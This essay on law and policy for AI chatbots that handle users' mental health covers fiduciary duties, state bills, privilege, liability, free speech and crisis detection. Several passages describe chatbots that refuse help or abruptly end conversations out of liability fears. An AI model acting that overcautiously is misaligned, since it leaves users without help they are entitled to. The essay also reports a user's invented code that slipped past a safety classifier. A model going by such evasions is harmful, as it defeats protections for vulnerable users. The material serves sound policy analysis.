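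Settlements make this worse. A company facing a sympathetic family and embarrassing documents has strong reasons to pay before trial, and a family that has lost a child has good reasons to accept. Neither has to care whether other developers learn what a safe design would have been. A legislature could at least decide whether AI systems are products, as the EU has done. The AI LEAD Act, which two American senators introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products, but courts would still have to work out what makes one defective.

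## The view that the company owes the user loyalty and confidentiality

A chatbot can be safe enough to satisfy a jury and still serve the company that runs it at the user's expense. Suppose the company sold a payday lender the news that Dale had lost his job. Product liability law would offer him little, because he has no injury. Several legal scholars think the company would still have wronged him and should owe him some of the duties that doctors and lawyers owe the people who confide in them.

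### What a doctor owes a patient

A patient usually can't tell whether he needs the operation his doctor recommends. He has to tell her things he would hide from most people, and he may be too ill to look for someone else. Because he depends on her and she could easily exploit this, the law makes her a fiduciary. She owes him loyalty, so she may not profit at his expense without his informed consent. She also has to treat him competently and keep what he tells her confidential. Lawyers owe their clients the same duties. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the law professor Daniel Solove quotes Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, who wrote in 1928 that a trustee must meet "something stricter than the morals of the market place".

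A professional can provide competent care and still be disloyal, as a California case shows. In 1976 doctors at UCLA removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukemia, an operation he needed. His doctor used the cells to develop a valuable cell line, and for years had Moore fly in from Seattle to give more samples without telling him why. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore could not sue for theft of his cells, but could sue because his doctor had hidden a financial interest. A company that trains its next model on what users confide also profits from what they give it, though it usually mentions this in its terms.

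Dale has some of the patient's problems. He can't see what the company does with his messages, or whether it tuned the replies to help him or to keep him subscribed. He has also told the assistant things he has told nobody else. But the company never claimed to be an expert on despair, and he can leave whenever he likes. Unequal knowledge isn't enough to create a fiduciary duty, since a mechanic knows far more about cars than most customers and is not their fiduciary. Advocates of a duty of loyalty therefore need to explain what is different about companies that hold people's secrets.

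### Information fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, gave the best-known explanation of this view in a 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*. As Balkin (2015) summarized it on his blog, online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they encourage people to trust them while keeping their operations secret, so users can't monitor what happens to their information. He called such companies information fiduciaries, whose duties could be narrower than a doctor's, depending on the business and the kind of trust it invites. He also wanted to protect privacy laws from free-speech challenges. A doctor who publishes a patient's secrets can't defend herself by citing the First Amendment, and Balkin thought the same could apply to an online company.

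In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that a company should owe people loyalty when it invites their trust, they make themselves vulnerable by revealing things, it controls both their data and what they experience online, and they do trust it. The company could then not design its products or use data in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The duty would cover only what they had entrusted to the company, and the most powerful companies would owe the most. Dale's assistant seems to meet all four conditions by the third week, though the company could dispute that a blank text box invites trust.

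Loyalty can mean doing what someone wants or doing what is good for him. A lawyer advises her client but generally has to follow his decisions, even bad ones. The trustee of a teenage orphan's money can refuse to buy him a sports car. Richards and Hartzog choose the trustee's version because most consumers know little about how companies use their data and have little power to object.

A duty of loyalty works better for data than for conversation. Hardly anyone wants a company to sell their secrets, so a user's wishes and interests rarely differ there. But they may differ a lot when Dale says he is fine and asks to return to his complaint, and a company with a general duty to pursue his best interests could start overruling an adult about his own life. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that a chatbot behave like an adviser and not a moral authority. It could warn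 a user about vaping and still tell him about vapes, but it would refuse to give advice on self-harm. The simplest version would apply the best-interests duty strictly to anything that benefits the company and leave most other choices to the user. Dale's assistant could then ask about the insurance money, but it could not withhold his complaint until he answered.

### Whether a company can serve users and shareholders

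The most influential criticism came from Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they argued that Balkin's model would do little about the power of the large platforms and might make lawmakers complacent about it. Their example was Facebook, whose directors already owed fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and they argued that what was good for users would often be bad for shareholders. Their *Symposium* post summarizing the essay adds that Facebook would have little economic reason to put users first as long as only advertisers paid it.

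Part of this objection has a good answer. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statute that required loyalty to users would limit them just as wage and pollution laws do. Asset managers with shareholders of their own already owe loyalty to their clients. Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends Balkin's model against the charge that it would undermine directors' duties. But if the duty is worded vaguely, a board can choose the reading that costs least, and shareholders will expect it to.

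The point about incentives is harder to answer. Someone who pays for a subscription is at least a customer, which most Facebook users weren't. But the company still earns more if that person keeps subscribing, and a companion app may earn the most from the people who would benefit most from leaving it. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, but users can't sue to enforce that balance.

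Khan and Pozen also thought Facebook was unlike a doctor because it offered access to a network instead of expert advice tailored to one person. This objection applies much less to a chatbot. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that the earlier proposal failed because platforms had no defined purpose, users delegated little to them, and users' vulnerability was of the wrong kind. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites the trust that fiduciary law protects. He thinks courts could recognize the duty without a new statute by looking at how a company markets and designs the system, what the system says about itself, and how people rely on it. Companies could not disclaim the duty in their standard terms.

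Under this test, a company that offers a therapy app would almost certainly owe its users loyalty, and so would one whose AI companion promises always to be there. A general assistant is near the other end of Marks's range, where users attribute to the system an authority it never claimed. Dale's reliance on the assistant would count in his favor, but he opened it to fix his résumé, so a court might well decide that the company owed him confidentiality and little else.

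### What the bills would forbid

A few legislators have tried to write loyalty into law. In North Carolina, Senator Burgin filed a first bill in March 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reports that it was still in committee a year later. In May 2026 he introduced another, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), which would forbid companies to process data or design chatbots "in ways that significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". It adds seven narrower duties. Four of these, on collection, personalization, gatekeeping and influence, match contexts for which Hartzog and Richards (2022) had proposed specific rules in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*.

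The bill defines best interests as "those interests affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention". A judge could use that definition to decide which interests count, but not what would be good for them. In 2026 the state's senators also tabled an amendment to House Bill 301 containing a similar duty.

As introduced in January 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) would have required a chatbot to maintain "a duty of loyalty to the user" if it had at least a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. Such a chatbot's operator could not have added features designed to "privilege the interests of the operator, developer, or a third-party" over those of a minor. By February 17, the amended text had dropped both phrases but kept the duties to reduce emotional dependence and show crisis messages. Legislators then sent the subject to a commission,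 JCOTS, for study. Its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), recommends trying again with a bill that targets design features, and says that separating companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy.

In June 2026, three advocacy groups took a different approach with the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law made up mostly of specific bans. A company could not sell chat logs or build an emotional profile of a user beyond what he had asked for. It would need an adult's consent to train a model on his messages and could not charge him more for refusing.

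These texts would affect three practices that loyalty is supposed to prevent.

| Practice | North Carolina SB 963 | Virginia SB 796, as introduced | People-First model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a lonely user to stay | Bars influence against his best interests; companies must try to prevent dependence | Companies must take reasonable steps to reduce dependence | Companies must turn off features that create an unreasonable risk of dependence, for minors only |
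| Advertising based on what he confided | Barred if it significantly conflicts with his best interests | Barred if a feature is meant to favor the advertiser over a minor | Barred for everyone |
| Steering him away from human help | Barred as influence against his best interests | Bars features that encourage minors to hide their use from parents | No specific rule |

The advertising ban is the easiest to apply, because an official can find out whether an advertising system reads users' messages. Utah already has a similar rule for mental health chatbots, and Winters and colleagues say that Meta has begun to target ads using chats. Deciding whether a chatbot has steered someone away from help is much harder. If it tells a user that his sister will never understand him, the reply may be disloyal, tactless, or correct. Virginia's wording would cover the reply only if someone had designed a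 feature to steer users away from help. North Carolina's wording depends on whether the design conflicts with the user's interests, so it could cover behavior that the model learned in training and nobody at the company wanted.

Critics object to this breadth. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) that courts have not defined such duties for these products, and that companies might respond by making companions harder for minors, or everyone, to use. Richards and Hartzog reply that negligence is vague too, that court decisions clarify a standard over time, and that companies find precise rules easier to game. They are right about negligence, but courts have had well over a century to define it. North Carolina's duty to "detect and prevent emotional dependence" covers products whose buyers want an emotional bond, and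 a cautious company could read it as a ban on selling them. A legislature would do better to start with specific bans like those in the model bill, and use a general duty of loyalty for practices nobody has thought of yet.

### Who can read what Dale wrote

Health privacy law usually doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot about their health, though many users probably assume it does. The main federal law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle records for them. It generally applies when a clinic offers its patients a chatbot, but it doesn't apply when Dale opens an assistant at home, even if he types the same words. Solove notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now have features that analyze people's medical records. A hospital's copy of a record stays protected, but the copy that a patient uploads to a consumer chatbot generally isn't.

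Other laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. In 2023 the online therapy service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the agency accused it of sharing clients' information with Facebook and others for advertising. Washington State's consumer health data law applies to companies outside health care. The European Union gives health data extra protection no matter who holds it, so whether a chatbot company resembles a clinic matters much less there.

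None of these laws gives users a privilege, which is the right to keep a conversation out of court. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man, and she didn't want his family's lawyers to see notes from her sessions with a social worker. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on confidence and trust, and that without a privilege, patients would never say much of what lawyers want to use as evidence.

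Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, comparing conversations with AI to those with a lawyer or doctor. A judge had just ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The reasoning in *Jaffee* applies to someone like Dale, who might never have written about the insurance money if he had expected a lawyer to read it. But OpenAI would also benefit from a privilege, since chat logs are the main evidence against it in many lawsuits. In therapy the privilege belongs to the patient, and a law for chatbots should follow that rule, so that a user or his family could release the logs and the company could not use the privilege to hide them.

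Courts have given users little protection so far. In the copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. The next month, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors use documents that a fraud defendant had written with Claude while preparing his defense. He held that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reason to expect confidentiality. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself with ChatGPT's help hand over the material. But the rule that protected her covers only preparation for a lawsuit, so it would not help Dale. Courts can also unseal a user's chats after the user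 dies, as one did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's.

Balkin would also restrict police access to users' information. Under existing doctrine, people can lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, but he argues that this should not apply when the company is a fiduciary. The model bill would require the government to get a wiretap warrant before compelling a company to produce chats. It would also forbid companies to represent that chats are confidential. This ban goes further than Colorado's and, read literally, would cover even companies that do keep chats confidential.

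### When confidentiality conflicts with a warning

If the company owes Dale confidentiality, it may not be free to warn Curtis Boyd. Lior's case for warnings depends on chats staying less confidential than therapy, so legislators who impose a duty of confidentiality will need a rule for when that duty conflicts with warning someone.

Therapists keep what clients tell them confidential by default, but confidentiality gives way to a serious danger. In *Tarasoff*, the California court wrote that the "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". HIPAA lets a provider disclose what is needed to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but only to someone who can reasonably prevent it. A therapist can therefore tell Boyd that he is in danger without telling him about Dale's marriage or suicidal thoughts. Ethical therapists also explain these limits at the first session, so clients know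 what they risk by talking.

The law can also allow a counselor to warn the police about a patient but bar her from testifying against him later. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), a psychiatrist had warned the authorities about a patient's threats against FBI agents. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the privilege still prevented her from testifying about them at his trial. Not all courts agree, but the distinction would be useful for chatbots. A company could alert the police to an imminent attack without giving prosecutors months of a user's conversations, and users would have less reason to fear that everything they wrote might become evidence.

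The new bills leave the conflict mostly unresolved. North Carolina's would require companies to detect and "report" emergencies, including threats to others, and to put users' safety above the company's other interests. It doesn't specify who should receive the reports or whether Dale comes before Boyd. Both versions of Virginia's bill would require a company to notify emergency services within 24 hours of learning that a user faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither covers people the user might hurt. The model bill limits only what the government can compel, so it seems to leave a company free to volunteer a warning.

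A company that copied the therapists' rule would have to state it plainly before anyone confided in it, and set a high threshold for disclosure. Dale's remark about the bar might not meet that threshold. The exception should also cover only disclosure. If every threat also lifted the duty of loyalty, a company could start advertising to the users who most needed protection.

### Which company owes the duty

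Marks puts the duty on the deployer because the deployer chose to place the system in front of a vulnerable user. Virginia's first version did the same, and defined an operator to include "a person deploying a chatbot built on another party's chatbot". The model bill is broader and covers anyone who creates, distributes or offers a chatbot, so a developer and a deployer could both be liable.

The duty of loyalty should usually fall on the deployer. The company that runs a wellness app, for example, decides whether to sell ads, when to ask for a renewal and whether to mention that a human therapist might suit the user better. The duty of confidentiality should bind every company that handles the user's messages, including the developer, whose servers process them. A promise of confidentiality from the deployer would be worth little if the developer could train on the messages or sell them.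 The deployer's contract with the developer can forbid this, but the user is not a party to that contract, so a statute should let the user enforce the duty directly against the developer.

Under fiduciary law, outsiders who help a fiduciary betray someone's trust can be liable. Solove describes *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which a court held that an insurer could be liable for persuading a doctor to breach a patient's confidence. By the same logic, a developer that knowingly helped a companion app exploit lonely users could be liable even if it had never dealt with them. A developer that merely rented out a general model, without knowing how the app used it, would have a good defense.

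## The view that new duties would do more harm than good

Some think tanks, free-speech lawyers and AI companies, along with the Trump administration, think most of the new duties would hurt the users that lawmakers want to protect. They don't agree on everything. AEI, a free-market think tank, criticizes Illinois's ban but points to Utah's disclosure rules as an alternative. The critics' main concerns are access to help, how companies react to lawsuits, free speech, and the cost of following fifty sets of rules. A small company with a wellness app could soon owe its users loyalty, confidentiality, a crisis protocol and a safe design, under rules that differ from state to state.

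### People with no therapist to go to

In August 2024, about 122 million Americans lived in areas that the federal government classed as short of mental health professionals. The government's national survey for that year found that only about half of adults with a mental illness had received treatment. Ching-Fang Sun and colleagues (2023) had callers pose as patients and call 948 psychiatrists in five states. Only 18.5% could see a new patient, and the median wait was 67 days in person or 43 days by video. Therapists may have shorter waits, but a session often costs $100 to $200 without insurance, and having insurance doesn't guarantee an appointment. In 2023, Senate staff called 120 mental health providers listed by private Medicare plans and could make an appointment only 18% of the time.

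Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Newsday that chatbots based on science and monitored by people could help before a crisis, but that companies weren't yet selling any. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth ran a promising trial of a therapy chatbot, complained that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective.

A ban like Illinois's, if it doesn't cover general assistants, mainly takes apps away from people who chose one built for counseling. Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to email their legislators. According to Newsday, Ash complained to them that the law had shut out Ash and similar apps but not the chatbots that legislators had meant to control. Many of those users could have opened ChatGPT instead. A ban that did cover general assistants would most hurt people who have no insurance, live far from a therapist,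 or have told nobody else about their problems.

Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bans, replies that only someone in a privileged position would offer a seriously ill person a bot because therapists are scarce. He has a point, because people with money would keep their therapists and legislators would have less reason to pay for more therapists. But he compares the bot with a therapist, and many of these people would otherwise see nobody.

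A better reply to the access argument is that the shortage of therapists also makes a bad chatbot more dangerous, because someone without a therapist may have nobody to notice that the chatbot is making him worse. The argument also works mainly against bans. Requiring chatbots to give users a hotline number doesn't take help away from anyone, and neither does forbidding companies to sell chat logs.

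### Companies that would rather end the conversation

Liability could reduce access even without a ban. A company that fears lawsuits may find it safest to have the assistant show a crisis line and stop talking at the first sign of distress. If Dale's assistant had done this when he mentioned the insurance money, he would have lost the only listener he had told. He would also have learned not to mention it again if he wanted to finish his complaint.

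This worry is reasonable, because courts treat acts more harshly than omissions. Every reply could be used as evidence that the company caused a death, while not replying is only a failure to help. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore end the conversation, even if continuing it would save more lives.

Some companies already appear to be acting defensively. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, after several families had sued it and before any law required the change. OpenAI began sending some emotional conversations to a different model in September 2025, and paying users complained that it had switched models without asking them. The next month Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without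 mental health problems. He said the company would relax the restrictions.

These cases don't prove that liability makes companies too cautious. Keeping children away from companion characters may have been the right decision, and OpenAI's partial retreat shows that customers push companies to be less cautious. The complaints came from the people who were most annoyed, so they don't show how many distressed users stopped asking for help.

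Doctors have faced this kind of liability for much longer. David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits. Of these, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine, often by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding patients with complicated problems. Doctors who resent lawsuits may exaggerate, so a study of spending by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) is more convincing. Active-duty members of the American military could not sue over care in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found that spending on inpatient care was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to patients.

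When an AI company gives a user a hotline number they don't need, it is doing the equivalent of ordering an unnecessary test, which is irritating but does little harm. Ending the conversation is more like avoiding a difficult patient, and could do real damage. Frakes and Gruber can't show how common this would be, because their patients were already in the hospital. Doctors can also earn money from extra tests, while a chatbot company loses subscribers if it drives people away.

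The law can reduce the problem by making it risky for a company to abandon a user as well. California's test for a design defect already lets a company argue that continuing the conversation has benefits, and Oregon requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. A legislature could also protect a company whose system keeps talking to the user under a published clinical protocol. Canada's Bill C-34 could have the opposite effect, because it would require a service to interrupt the conversation, and a cautious company could treat that as an instruction to end it.

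### Chiles v. Salazar

The First Amendment limits both the laws that legislatures pass to restrict speech and the damages that courts award for it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass this test. Because a counseling chatbot only talks, its maker can argue that any rule about its replies is a rule about speech.

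The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made this argument much stronger. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado, which had forbidden counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She uses no drugs or physical methods, and she challenged the law only as it applied to her talk therapy. The lower courts treated therapy as professional conduct that happens to involve speech, so they asked only whether the law was a rational way to protect children.

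Eight justices ruled for Chiles on March 31, 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint, since a counselor could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test, so it did not formally strike down the law.

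Gorsuch called the question narrow, and the opinion still allows several kinds of regulation. States can still require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts in their commercial speech and punish fraud. Malpractice suits differ from Colorado's law because a plaintiff has to prove that a breach of duty injured him, which leaves more room for speech. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law restricting what counselors say without favoring one viewpoint would be a harder case, and that the strictest test might not apply to it.

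Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that therapy that consists only of talk might become "effectively unregulatable". When a state disciplines an incompetent talk therapist, it is also objecting to what the therapist said, and Jackson doubted that anyone could regulate the quality of care without favoring some viewpoints over others. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) reports that the American Psychological Association was "deeply concerned" about the ruling's wider effects.

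### What is left of licensing for talk

The opinion has support for both sides on whether a state can require a license for therapy. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications and not her opinions, which suggests that a state can still require a degree and an exam. But he noted that the first state law licensing counselors apparently dates only from 1976, and a state that wants an exception for a category of speech must show a long tradition of regulating it.

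A Louisiana case may test this. The nonprofit law firm CIR represents two licensed trauma therapists who want to describe their work as "psychological", a word the state reserves for psychologists. Louisiana also defines the practice of psychology broadly and lets only psychologists engage in it. The ruling also weakens the earlier decision against Heather Del Castillo, the Florida health coach, because the appeals court had treated her diet advice as professional conduct.

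Before the ruling, AEI thought *Chiles* could show how to challenge Illinois's ban on AI therapy, but the decision only partly does so. Illinois forbids unlicensed therapy whatever opinions the therapist holds, so Kagan's harder question would apply. The state could also argue that it is requiring a qualified person, as licensing laws always have.

The ban's biggest weakness under strict scrutiny is probably that it still lets general assistants offer the same sympathy, as long as nobody calls it therapy. Colorado had a similar problem, because its lawyer conceded that life coaches could lawfully give the advice the state forbade Chiles to give.

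The ruling affects some of the proposed duties much more than others:

| Duty | How *Chiles* bears on it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI, or give a hotline number | States may usually require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | Survives, though a company could argue that a conversation is not commercial speech |
| Don't claim a license that nobody holds | States may punish fraud | Survives |
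| Pay damages for a death | The plaintiff must prove breach and injury | Often survives, but less surely if the claim depends only on words |
| Offer therapy only through a licensed person | Neutral between viewpoints, but counselor licensing is recent | Uncertain |
| Don't flatter the user | Forbids praise and allows criticism, which resembles a rule about viewpoint | Vulnerable |

New York and Washington might argue that their rules on flattery regulate a manipulative design, not an opinion. This argument is more plausible when the users are children and the flattery keeps them from logging off.

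### The speech defense in the chatbot suits

Companies have used the First Amendment against private lawsuits as well as statutes. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Character.AI filed the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits and argued that free speech barred all the tort claims against it. The judge in *Garcia* refused to accept this argument "at least for now" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). The free-speech group FIRE then supported an early appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that civil liability can threaten speech, as government regulation does.

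*Chiles* has given companies a new precedent to cite. Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, describe a suit by RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. RealPage says that New York's ban on such software restricts advice and therefore speech. The state answers that fixing prices is illegal, while the therapy Chiles offered generally was not. The same distinction could matter for chatbots, because it would help a plaintiff suing over a chatbot that helped someone commit a murder more than one suing over a chatbot that gave bad advice about a marriage.

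The Florida State University suit will test the limits of the defense. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be killer. A librarian who tells a student when the campus is busiest hasn't taken part in a crime, and everyone would be worse off if librarians had to suspect each person who asked.

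The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Some precedents help her. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), California's supreme court upheld a verdict against a radio station after a teenager racing to find its disc jockey for a contest forced another driver off the road. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and nobody thinks OpenAI had that intent.

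PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she also faults OpenAI for not building in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. This part of her claim doesn't depend on what ChatGPT told the gunman. Failing to alert anyone is hard to describe as speech, so OpenAI's better answer to this part is that it had no duty to warn.

The speech defense should probably succeed when a chatbot gives a stranger facts he could have found on a campus website, but it should be weaker when the user has revealed what he intends and the reply encourages him.

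### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. If a man libels his neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue him but not Facebook. Technology companies have relied on Section 230 for decades, but Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, thinks the law may be growing less favorable to them.

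Section 230 fits AI-generated text poorly because it covers only information that somebody else provided. Anyone who helps create or develop content, even in part, counts as its provider, and the company's own model produces a chatbot's replies. During a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text.

A company could answer that its model only recombines what people wrote in the training data, but the same could be true of most human authors. The company could also say that the user supplied the idea. This is more plausible on Character.AI, where a user may have written that a character is a psychiatrist, but even there the model wrote the offer to assess someone for medication.

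The two defenses are also awkward to combine. A company that claims free speech protection for its chatbot's replies usually presents them as its own expression, but to use Section 230 it must attribute them to someone else. It can partly avoid this conflict by relying on users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did.

### One national rule

A chatbot company that operates nationwide must already follow different definitions, triggers and reporting rules in a dozen states. Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called Illinois's law "very muddy" and doubted that states could keep up with the technology. A large company can hire lawyers for every state, but a small one may block users in some states or never launch. Supporters of a single federal rule think these differences between states protect the biggest companies from competition.

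President Trump adopted this position in an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state ones. The draft was supposed to spare state laws on child safety, but that exception doesn't bind the task force, and the order lists no exception for professional licensing.

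An executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that federal agencies can't override state AI laws either, and it has contested every federal attempt to do so since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is slightly too confident about agencies, which can sometimes override state law if Congress has given them the power.

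The administration has so far concentrated on other kinds of AI law. Its July 2026 proposal named a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), although Colorado had already repealed that law. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had challenged the law in April on free-speech grounds. The judge paused the case, and the repeal in May left little for the court to decide. xAI also tried and failed to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

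Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of the leading AI developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

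That draft would override state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Depending on the final wording, it might not affect rules on licensing and hotline notices, because these concern what a deployer offers and displays. New York's ban on flattering minors would be at greater risk, because a company may have to retrain its model to comply.

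States have kept legislating. In the same week, Tennessee and Idaho passed laws that bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the November 2026 elections but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

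The case for a single national rule is good if Congress actually writes one. Overriding state laws without replacing them would leave users with fewer protections. It would also keep researchers from learning whether Oregon's crisis rule works better than Nebraska's, which they can only do while both are in force. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states add stricter protections, as it did with HIPAA, the health privacy law. That would help users in states with no rules, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want.

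## Whether a company can tell which users are in danger

The proposed duties assume that a company can recognize a user in danger, but they require two different abilities. A crisis protocol needs software that detects when someone writes about suicide, and software has become fairly good at this. A duty to warn Curtis Boyd would require someone to predict whether Dale will attack him, and even psychiatrists are poor at predicting violence.

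### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures on chatbot users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of an unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

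ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the 0.15% who showed signs of suicidal planning were about 1.2 million people. If the percentages were the same among today's 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the percentages.

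OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having outside experts review its definitions, and measuring how often real conversations matched them. It called the results an initial analysis that might change substantially, because small differences in method greatly affect the count of something so rare. The work also involves judgment, and the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

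The 0.15% figure is based on what users wrote, and most of those users will not attempt suicide that week. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 2,000 of 1.2 billion users would die in an average week. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT beforehand, they would make up about one in 900 of the users who showed explicit signs. Such signs are a very good reason to ask someone how he is, but a poor way to predict whether he will die.

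### Noticing talk of suicide

Most tests of detection use invented conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used real ones from the mental health app Ash, though four of the six researchers work for the company that makes it. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. A language model acting as a judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, so just over half of its flags were right. With only six cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

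A much smaller share of the same judge's flags would be right on ChatGPT. Real cases made up 1% of the Ash conversations. If they made up only 0.15%, and the judge made errors at the same rate, about 15% of its flags would be right.

Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 conversations and found 80 real cases that the app's separate safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the classifier did not detect the risk when the user later wrote only in the code.

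Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a detector built by their employer, Sword Health, on 400 simulated conversations. It caught 92% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. The false alarm rate would presumably be lower across all of ChatGPT, where most people are not discussing their mental health. But in about a fifth of the risky conversations, the detector flagged the danger at least two turns after psychologists did.

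The detector was less reliable at identifying threats to other people. Areias and colleagues first counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist thought so, and 84% of the detector's warnings about violence were right by that standard. When they required a majority to agree, the figure fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. The psychologists usually agreed on whether a conversation showed a risk of suicide, but they agreed much less on whether one showed a risk of violence.

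Long conversations are still a weak point, or at least an untested one. Areias and colleagues found no decline with length, but only 47 of their conversations had 19 or more turns, and Dale has been writing for a month. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and the company keeps the notes for a limited time for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. In long test conversations, a package of changes improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

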